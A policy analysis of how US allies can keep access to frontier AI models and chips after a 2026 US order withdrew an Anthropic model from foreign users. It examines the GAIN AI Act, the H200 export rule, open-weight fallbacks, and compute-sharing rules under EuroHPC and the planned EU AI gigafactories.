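Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 waited longer. European governments were still asking for access in early July, shortly before a NATO summit in Ankara. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports that at first only a few countries, including the UK, could even run evaluations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got the model in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Anthropic's own caution may have caused part of that delay.

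Woodward and Rogoyski think what happened in June was more likely part of a pattern than an aberration. The evidence since then supports them. On the day of the second letter, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In mid-July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

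### What the withdrawal shows about compute

Suppose a French hospital had been using Fable 5 through a data centre in Paris. On 13 June it would have lost access to the model, even though the building, the chips and the power supply hadn't changed. Even if the chips had been French-owned, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to serve the hospital. Hosting AI hardware therefore doesn't give an ally secure access to the closed models that run on it.

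British users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had worked with Anthropic to test the model's safeguards before its release.

However, nobody lost any chips. The same servers could run other models the next day, so most businesses could replace Fable 5 quickly if they were willing to use something weaker. Some had already built it into their work and had to stop mid-task, but it had been public for only three days. Withdrawing a model that banks and hospitals had relied on for a year would do much more damage. Cyber defenders with access to Mythos 5 had a harder time replacing it, since open-weight models take about half a year to match the best closed ones.

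The order also affected Americans, which may have helped end it quickly. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users, it could have cut off only them, and the government would have faced less pressure at home. AI companies have good reasons to verify who their customers are, but better verification would also make it easier to cut off an ally.

The government's legal authority is uncertain. The letter relied on the power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and the power to stop exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. According to Mayer Brown, treating a model as a controlled item is novel, and so is treating remote access to one as an export. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips avoids the second issue by regulating the hardware. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter, but the department has withdrawn the requirement,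 so a court may never rule on it. Until one does, an ally has to plan for the possibility of another such letter.

### Home buyers first

A rule that favours domestic buyers harms an ally more slowly than a withdrawal does, because the ally keeps the chips it has but can't get new ones on time. The best-known proposal is the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), led by Senator Jim Banks. It would give American companies a right of first refusal on advanced AI chips before their makers could export them to certain countries. Its supporters say American customers shouldn't have to wait in line behind Chinese technology companies.

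Whether it would affect allies depends on the version. The September 2025 text in the Congressional Record (2025) required a licence for exports to any country outside three listed groups, and applicants had to certify that American customers had priority. The groups include most close US allies, so Germany and Japan would have been exempt, but Saudi Arabia, a partner outside the groups, would have had to wait behind American buyers. Banks introduced a narrower bill in November 2025. In the text published by the US Congress, the requirement covers only buyers that are located or headquartered in a "country of concern", or whose ultimate parent is, so an ally's own companies would not have to wait behind American buyers.

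Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that a buyer has little reason to negotiate seriously if an American company can take the chips at the last minute. The bill would also require sellers to announce pending deals, which Brookings expects to lower the chips' value. Both effects would hurt sellers more under the September version because it covered more countries.

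CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compares the act to the AI Diffusion Rule and reports that the Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The House version didn't include it, and the White House opposed it. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration feared that the act would undermine efforts to sell American technology around the world and conflict with recent chip deals with China. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) cited two sources who expected Congress to leave the act out of the final defence bill, and Congress did.

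A June 2026 article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes Banks promoting the GAIN bill again. But *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), from July, lists three other chip bills, but not GAIN, as likely parts of the Senate's next defence bill.

### What the H200 rule protects

The US government adopted a weaker form of home-buyer priority in January 2026, when it relaxed its controls on China. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security judges certain exports to China case by case instead of refusing most of them, as it would have before. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,832, qualifies.

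To benefit, an exporter has to meet three conditions on supply:

- **Orders.** The exports must not delay any existing or new order for the exporter's advanced chips from customers in the United States, allowing for normal lead times.
- **Factory capacity.** Production for China must not take up capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** The total TPP of a chip model sent to China can be at most half of what customers in the United States have received since the model went on sale.

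If BIS enforced the first two conditions strictly, American buyers would have strong protection. TSMC makes the H200 and the newer B200 on closely related production processes, so a new batch of H200s for China could easily displace chips for an American data centre. But to prove a violation, BIS would have to know what TSMC would otherwise have made. The allowance for normal lead times also weakens the rule, because if customers routinely wait nine months, an exporter can argue that a nine-month wait is not a delay. And unlike the GAIN AI Act, the rule gives American buyers no notice of a planned sale and no right to claim the chips.

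The volume limit is looser than it looks because it counts deliveries from a chip's launch. If Nvidia had already delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China without delivering another one at home.

The rule does not protect allied buyers. Suppose that in a chip's first year its maker has 100,000 to sell, and that customers in the United States order 70,000, German companies 30,000 and Chinese companies 30,000. The maker has to fill the American orders first and can send up to 35,000 chips to China. It could therefore sell the remaining 30,000 to the Chinese companies and none to the German ones. An American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt would also be unprotected, since the rule covers only orders for use in the United States.

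BIS can also change these conditions without Congress. It issued the rule without prior notice or public comment, and it could tighten or drop the protections in the same way.

### Export packages and declarations

The US government has offered its partners closer ties through the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department opened to applications in April 2026. American companies form consortia and compete for federal support to sell foreign partners a "full stack" of AI technology, such as infrastructure, models and tools in one package (CNAS, *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution*, 2026). In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (2026), Fedasiuk also favours exporting American compute, though not to China.

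The other offer is Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration that the United States launched with several partners in December 2025. Its members promise to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The EU joined in June 2026, the same month Europeans lost access to Fable 5.

Such ties plausibly protect allies, because the more each side invests in the other, the more both would lose from a break. If American companies have built data centres across Europe and earn a growing share of their revenue there, a cut-off would cost them a lot of money. The United States also needs Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips.

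The June withdrawal suggests how cutting off access can hurt the supplier. According to the legal site Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. A Japanese laboratory soon promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare sees these announcements as responses to the order, which is plausible for the marketing, but the companies must have started training the models long before. CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers and that it will be hard to win back their trust.

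Satellite navigation is a precedent for this kind of reaction. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Allies' threat to build their own systems is weaker for AI, because Galileo can locate a European ship about as well as GPS can, while a European AI model would probably lag behind the American ones.

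The case against relying on these ties is that the people who order a withdrawal don't suffer most of the losses it causes. Anthropic lost business in June, but the Commerce Department made the decision. Allies can retaliate through the supply chain, but only slowly. A non-binding declaration doesn't require the United States to consult anyone first or to pay compensation afterwards.

Buying a full stack can also make an ally more vulnerable to losing access. A country with American chips, a local cloud company and a choice of models can replace one of them at a time. If all three come from one American consortium, a single order from Washington can affect them all.

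It is hard to tell whether commercial pressure shortened the June withdrawal. The government reversed its decision within three weeks, as one would expect if the case for integration is right. But by then Anthropic had fixed the reported flaw and promised the government early access to future models, so the government could also claim to have got what it wanted.

### Testing the remedies

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that allies negotiate guarantees, put notice periods in their contracts, run models in domestic data centres and keep open-weight models in reserve. CNAS agrees about open-weight models but proposes no guarantees or notice periods. It would prefer the export programme to fund technical protections and favour bids with local partners.

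| Remedy | What breaking it would cost the supplier | After a change of government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise by one administration | Trust and future sales | The next one can drop it at once |
| Guarantee in a US statute | The same, plus any penalty in the law | Lasts until Congress repeals it |
| Notice period in a company's contract | Damages, unless the company was obeying an order | The contract lasts but doesn't bind the government |
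| Closed model in a domestic data centre | Licence fees and future sales | Lasts only as long as the licence |
| Stored open-weight model on domestic chips | Nothing: the supplier can only withhold later versions and new chips | Lasts as long as the chips |

Woodward and Rogoyski want standing assurances of access, like those for energy supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if the supplier breaks its commitments. But such commitments may not last. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement under a new president, and the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule within four months of taking office. A statute would last longer, but it would have to limit the Commerce Department's power to send letters like the one of 12 June.

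An ally could make a breach more damaging to the United States by linking the guarantee to something the United States needs, such as servicing for lithography machines. The ally would probably hesitate to withhold that servicing, since it needs the chips those machines make. It may also have to make concessions to get a guarantee. The United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access.

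An exemption for allies also has to be workable. In June Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, but two weeks later the government approved a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Allied governments could agree in advance on a similar list of hospitals, power companies and cyber agencies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that AI companies build systems to keep such users connected when everyone else loses access.

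**Notice periods.** A contract can require a company to give 90 days' notice before ending a service, but it can't stop a government from cutting off access sooner. A notice period would help in a case like June's only if it also bound the government, and a government that fears an imminent cyberattack is unlikely to agree to that. It might agree to give organisations on the agreed list 30 days' notice if it could still suspend unknown users at once. That would be long enough for a prepared hospital to move to another model, but not for a country to build a data centre.

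**Local inference.** Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic system for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run its largest open-weight model, Kimi K3. At $40,000 per chip, the chips for one copy would cost about $2.6 million, and $100 million would buy enough for 39 copies. A country that bought the chips under one US president could probably keep using them under the next, even if the new administration refused to sell it more.

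The choice of model matters as much as where it runs. If a ministry ran a closed American model on its own machines, it would still depend on a licence, since the June letter also covered transfers within a foreign country. Confidential computing, one of the protections CNAS recommends, keeps a cloud company from reading its customers' data but doesn't stop it from closing their accounts.

CNAS also warns that keeping everything in one country is risky. A 2021 fire at a data centre in Strasbourg destroyed the data of thousands of customers. When Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the UAE, Emirati data rules had limited the use of backups abroad. A government that moves all its computing home to escape American orders becomes more exposed to fires and missiles. It could reduce both risks by keeping a second copy with another ally, perhaps in a shared centre.

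**Open-weight fallbacks.** An open-weight model is the only one of these remedies that no foreign government can revoke, provided the country has stored the files and has the chips to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski warn against relying on a hosted copy, because a government can order the host to stop. They also recommend regularly testing the switch from the closed model to the stored one. Even the US government takes similar precautions. A June 2026 presidential memorandum tells its national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

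The supply of new open-weight models is less secure. Many of the best are Chinese, and CNAS reports that Beijing has drafted export controls that could restrict them. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly supported open models, arguing that defenders need systems as capable as the attackers'. CNAS wants the export programme to offer American open-weight models that have passed safety evaluations, which would give allies a second source.

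A stored model also becomes outdated. It can still summarise documents or sort security alerts years later, and Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive work doesn't need the strongest models. But a model stored in 2026 will be a poor defence against attackers using models from 2028. A cyber agency that needs the newest closed models has no good fallback, so it depends on a negotiated guarantee, which a later US government may not keep.

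## Sharing compute among allies: who gets how much, when, and who decides

An ally that doubts American guarantees and can't afford enough chips alone can buy them jointly with other countries. The partners then need four rules to share access. A division rule sets how much capacity or time each member gets. A priority rule determines whose work runs first in a crisis. An inspection rule determines who can check what the machines are doing and who can stop a job. An exit rule determines what a member keeps if it leaves or the others expel it.

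### One cluster, three allies

Suppose three allies pay 70%, 20% and 10% of the cost of a cluster of 10,000 H100s. Running day and night, the cluster provides 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If the allies divide the time by contribution, the smallest contributor gets 8.76 million. It could use them as 1,000 chips all year, which suits a service that people use every day, or as the whole cluster for 36.5 days, which suits training.

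The allies could instead give every member the same minimum. If each gets 15% and they divide the other 55% by contribution, the smallest member has

15 + 0.10 × 55 = 20.5%

of the time, more than twice what it paid for.

Or they could divide the time according to contribution in ordinary months and give the largest funder priority in a crisis. The table shows the smallest member's chip-hours in a year with a three-month crisis, assuming the largest funder claims every chip it can during the crisis.

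| Rule | Nine ordinary months | Three-month crisis | Whole year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By contribution | 6.6 million | 2.2 million | 8.8 million (10%) |
| Minimum of 15% each | 13.5 million | 4.5 million | 18.0 million (20.5%) |
| First call for the largest funder | 6.6 million | 0 | 6.6 million (7.5%) |
| First call, but partners keep half their usual share | 6.6 million | 1.1 million | 7.7 million (8.8%) |

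Over the whole year, first call reduces the smallest member's hours by only a quarter. An annual report would show three countries sharing the cluster, with 77.5%, 15% and 7.5% of the time and an HHI of about 6,290, not far above the 5,400 for division by contribution. These annual figures hide the crisis itself, when one member has the whole cluster and the HHI is 10,000.

Suppose the smallest member's cyber agency needs ten copies of a large model to defend the power grid during the same crisis. At 40 chips per copy, that takes 400 chips. The country usually has 1,000 chips, but it would have none during the crisis. If partners keep half their usual share, it would have 500, which is enough, and the largest funder would still get 85% of the cluster. The largest funder might offer to repay the lost hours later. That would help a university whose research can wait, but it wouldn't help the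 cyber agency during an attack.

A priority rule must also specify who can declare a crisis. If votes are proportional to funding and a simple majority decides, the ally that paid 70% wins every vote. If each member has one vote, the two allies that together paid 30% can take the machine away from the largest funder, which would be foolish to accept such a rule. A compromise is to require a majority of members as well as a majority of the funding. The largest funder then has a veto but needs the support of at least one partner to win a vote.

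If the cluster is in the largest funder's territory, its government can order the operator to disconnect the partners, regardless of the agreement or its voting rules. Having sites in two different countries would give the partners some protection.

### How EuroHPC divides machine time

The EU and participating states already buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) lists one of them, JUPITER in Germany, among the world's ten most powerful systems.

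The 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC, published on EUR-Lex, ties time to money. For the largest machines and for quantum computers, the Union's share of the time is

Union's contribution ÷ total cost of ownership, up to 50%.

For mid-range and industrial machines the limit is 35%. The state that hosts the machine gets the rest. If several states form a hosting consortium, they agree how to divide it, and a state that joins later can't reduce the Union's share. For example, if the Union pays half the cost of a machine, the host 40% and a partner 10%, the Union gets 4,380 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The partner gets 876 if the consortium divides its half by contribution, but the regulation doesn't guarantee this.

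Researchers, public bodies and companies can apply for time in the Union's half if they are from a member state or a country associated with the EU's research or digital programmes. Independent experts review the applications. Public users pay nothing, and small companies may pay nothing for innovation work. Commercial customers pay market prices and can have at most 20% of the Union's time, which is at most 10% of the machine. A country that has never hosted a supercomputer can therefore use one, but how much time it gets depends on the quality of its applications.

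EuroHPC's priority rule is broad. The machines are mainly for civilian work, but when the Union asks, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access, without a vote, for health or climate emergencies, for crisis management, and for anything "the Union considers essential for its security and defence". The clause appears in an article about the Union's own share of the time, but it refers to access to the supercomputers in general. If the Union can take only its own half, the researchers who had booked that time lose it, at no loss to the host states. If it can take more, a host state could be in the same position as the smallest ally above. EuroHPC's governing board, which represents the Union and the participating states, sets the detailed conditions, so the states can at least try to settle this beforehand.

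The operator of each machine must have a certified procedure for auditing its costs and its users' hours, and must report to the board every January. An audit of hours would show whether a host had taken more than its share, but not what anyone had computed. The Court of Justice of the EU has jurisdiction over disputes about the hosting agreement.

EuroHPC can transfer a large machine to its host five years or more after the machine passes its acceptance test, and the host pays its remaining value. If world compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a five-year-old machine's share of world compute is less than 1% of what it was at the start, so the transfer has little strategic value for the host.

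### The gigafactories

EuroHPC's machines are too small to train leading AI models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* describes even the best "AI factories", the EU's existing public AI computing centres, as suited mainly to mid-range models. The regulation lets EuroHPC support much larger centres called AI gigafactories.

The EU plans seven AI gigafactories, according to McNeil (2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and be about four times as powerful as the EU's current AI data centres. The EU is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors.

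Most of the public money is not yet certain. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase, which member states must at least match. A further €4 billion depends on a post-2027 EU budget that has not been adopted. If the states match the EU exactly, only about €2 billion of the €10 billion does not depend on that budget. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that projects can start with up to twice as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory, and must reach at least four times as many in the second phase. The advertised 100,000 chips therefore seem to belong to the phase without secure funding.

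By early December 2026, EuroHPC had not chosen anyone to build a gigafactory. It opened the call for bids on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November, which it later extended, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidding for one of the two groups of projects closed on 3 December. The other group has until 4 February 2027 because some member states still have to finish their budget procedures and commit their share. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, had expected awards around the start of 2027, which now looks too early for the second group. The gigafactories are due to start operating in mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

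The gigafactories will share compute differently from the supercomputers. Private consortia will build, finance and run the gigafactories, and public bodies will commit in advance to buying time on them. The EU can buy time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing hardware. If member states buy the same amount, public purchases can reach about a third of that cost. The operator has to find customers for the remaining capacity.

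Those customers don't have to be European. Open Future quotes tender documents that let hyperscalers be "anchor customers", large early tenants that make a project financially safe. Hyperscalers can keep control over the services they run there, which "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Amazon could therefore rent a large part of a gigafactory and decide who uses that part. Bidders that rely on a few big tenants must present a plan with deadlines for finding others. Open Future sees a tension here, since the EU wants gigafactories partly so that it depends less on these same companies.

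The rules on who runs the sites are stricter. The company that represents each consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be under EU control. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) notes that "high-risk vendors" can't supply the sites. American chip companies can supply them, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure the hardware.

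Even if all seven sites were complete by mid-2028, with chips five times as fast as an H100, they would have 3.5 million H100-equivalents. That would be about 1.6% of the world's stock if the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. The gigafactories could keep European ministries and laboratories running, but they would hardly change Europe's share of the world's computing power.

### Allied coordination without a shared machine

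Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a looser arrangement for the United States and other democracies. Their "compute coalition" would have no formal international structure, and its members would share rules and supplies rather than machines.

One part is a mutual fast track for investment. When a Canadian fund wants to finance a data centre in Germany, or a Japanese company one in Texas, national authorities may first check the deal for security risks. Coalition members would speed up these checks for each other. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, compared with $441 million if its electricity price doubled. They put the cost of a three-month delay at $178 million. A fast track could therefore be worth more to a developer than many subsidies, and it costs the government little.

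The coalition would also have a joint policy for parts of the supply chain its members don't control, above all critical minerals, whose processing China dominates. India, Japan and the United States, where demand is strong, could guarantee purchases from new mines and refineries, and South Korea could provide cheap financing. The members would also agree on common standards for testing AI models, reporting incidents and securing data centres. A member that met the security standards might get preferential access to exports, as in the AI Diffusion Rule, but on terms it had helped negotiate.

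All this would help allies build more capacity. But the proposal has no rule for dividing machine time and none for a crisis, so a country with few chips would still have few when a crisis began. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that allies' worries about American reliability are understandable. They answer that the allies have no adequate substitute for American technology and capital, which is true at present but doesn't make the United States more reliable.

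### A joint project under American leadership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together, in partnership with private companies. The largest training runs would move into facilities with extensive security controls. The partnership would start with a pilot project and, if that went well, expand, then absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

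Cost is a large part of the argument for a joint project. Belfield projected that a training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 200 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Such a run would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Hardly any company or state could pay for that alone. Belfield also argues that a joint project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single company or country. He acknowledges that the case is weaker if better methods make such large runs unnecessary.

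Allies would join largely to get advanced chips. A companion proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let countries import such chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of advanced AI. This would strongly discourage countries from leaving, since they could presumably lose their supply of new chips as well as their place in the project.

The Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35 aircraft, suggests how an American-led project might treat its partners. Eight countries helped pay for development, and those that paid more had more influence. In 2019 the United States expelled one of them, Turkey, for buying a Russian air-defence system, and refused to deliver the F-35s already built for Turkey. A compute partnership on this model might keep its clusters in the United States and give partners limited time on them. Those partners would be in a weaker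 position than F-35 buyers, who keep the jets they have received after a quarrel, even if spare parts stop coming. A cluster's operator could end a partner's access entirely by closing its account.

### A reserve for smaller powers

Smaller countries could pool enough chips to keep hospitals, power grids and cyber agencies supplied, but not enough to compete with leading developers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that coalitions of middle powers would have the scale to compete with China, but a reserve for essential services doesn't need that scale.

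Pooling saves money if the members' emergencies happen at different times. Suppose five countries would each need 1,000 chips after a fire or an attack on their main data centre, and each has a 5% chance of such an emergency in any year. If the emergencies are independent, the chance that three or more countries have one in the same year is about 0.1%. A pool of 2,000 chips is then almost always enough, while five separate reserves would require 5,000 in total.

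An order from Washington would hit several members at once. If it cut off all five, the 2,000 chips would give each country 400, or 40% of what it needs. Countries that mainly fear fires and missiles can therefore save a lot by pooling, while those that mainly fear a cut-off by a common supplier need nearly as many chips as they would alone. The pool would still help them somewhat, because each could keep its fallback running at a site abroad.

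EuroHPC has a weak version of a crisis reserve. Under the January 2026 regulation, member states can lend it time on their AI factories and gigafactories, but the lending is voluntary and covers only time that nobody has already booked, so there may be none in a crisis. A real reserve would need an obligation to stop less important work. Until a crisis, researchers could use the chips on condition that they give them up at short notice.

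The table compares the schemes on the four rules. The entries for the reserve are one possible design.

| Scheme | Division | Priority in a crisis | Inspection | Exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EuroHPC supercomputers | By funding; Union at most 50% | Direct access at the Union's request | Yearly audit of hours | Host may take over the machine after five years |
| AI gigafactories | Public bodies get the time they buy | No operating agreements yet | No operating agreements yet | Consortium must last at least five years |
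| Phillips-Robins and colleagues' coalition | None; each country keeps its own | None | Common testing and security standards | Possible loss of preferential exports |
| Belfield's partnership | Probably limited time for partners | Probably an American decision | International agency checks national regulation | Possible loss of chip imports |
| Pooled reserve | By need | Members that have lost capacity | Each host, with visits by the others | Each country keeps the chips on its soil |

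### Leaks, free riders and slow decisions

Critics of sharing can argue that a group's secrets are only as safe as its least careful member. If each member independently has a 5% chance per year of leaking a secret, three members have a 14% chance of at least one leak, and 27 members have a 75% chance. This is a strong objection to giving every member a copy of the best model, but a much weaker one to sharing machine time, because a member can run its own work on a cluster without seeing anyone else's. Excluding suspect companies also helps, which is why the Council of the European Union strengthened the safeguards on gigafactory partners from outside the participating states. Keeping everything with one company is not especially safe either. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal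 employees.

In the three-ally example, the 15% minimum lets the smallest member free ride by giving it 10.5 percentage points more time than it paid for. At $40,000 per chip, the cluster costs $400 million, so this subsidy is worth $42 million. The larger members might be willing to pay that if the small one provides a site with spare electricity, or if they want its vote. Otherwise, they can divide the time strictly by contribution. EuroHPC combines the two approaches, and the Commission can cut or suspend the Union's funding if the states fail to pay their share.

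There is strong evidence that joint decisions are slow. In June 2025 the Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in gigafactories. That month, OpenAI's site in Abilene received its first Nvidia chips, and by December it was running about 100,000 of them, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. No gigafactory will reach that number before mid-2028. Since June 2025, the EU has had to change a law, collect promises from national governments and then give them more time to keep those promises.

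Most of that delay came from agreeing on rules and money. The choice among the bids has not yet been made, and EuroHPC JU gives member states no part in it, to keep it fair and objective. Getting access to a finished machine can be much quicker if the members have agreed on the priority rule in advance, because EuroHPC's executive director can then grant emergency access without calling a meeting. A mutual fast track also avoids the delay, because it needs no common budget. Allies that have lost access this month can't rely on a joint project that starts from nothing.

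Joint schemes can also duplicate spending. Seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each can't train one model as easily as a single site with 700,000 could, although separate sites protect against fires and attacks and work well for running finished models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that governments shouldn't subsidise data centres at all, since the industry is already profitable. This objection is harder to answer, because a government that buys ordinary cloud time from a gigafactory gets little that it couldn't have bought from a commercial provider, probably sooner. Public money makes more sense if it buys something commercial customers rarely get, such as guaranteed hours in a crisis, and the gigafactory contracts could still include this.

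The last objection is that sharing spreads access among members but may leave outsiders facing a single bloc instead of several separate suppliers. This is partly the aim for Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to dominate the supply chain together. The bloc could reduce this effect by admitting outsiders on published terms, and EuroHPC can already sign agreements that open gigafactories to companies from non-member countries.

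A bloc may also be more restrained than its strongest member would be alone, but only if the other members can block that member's decisions. If decisions by the three allies require a majority of members as well as a majority of funding, the ally that provides 70% of the funding needs a partner's consent to cut off an outsider. If votes are proportional to funding, that ally can deny the outsider the whole cluster, including the 30% its partners paid for, even if both partners want to keep supplying it.
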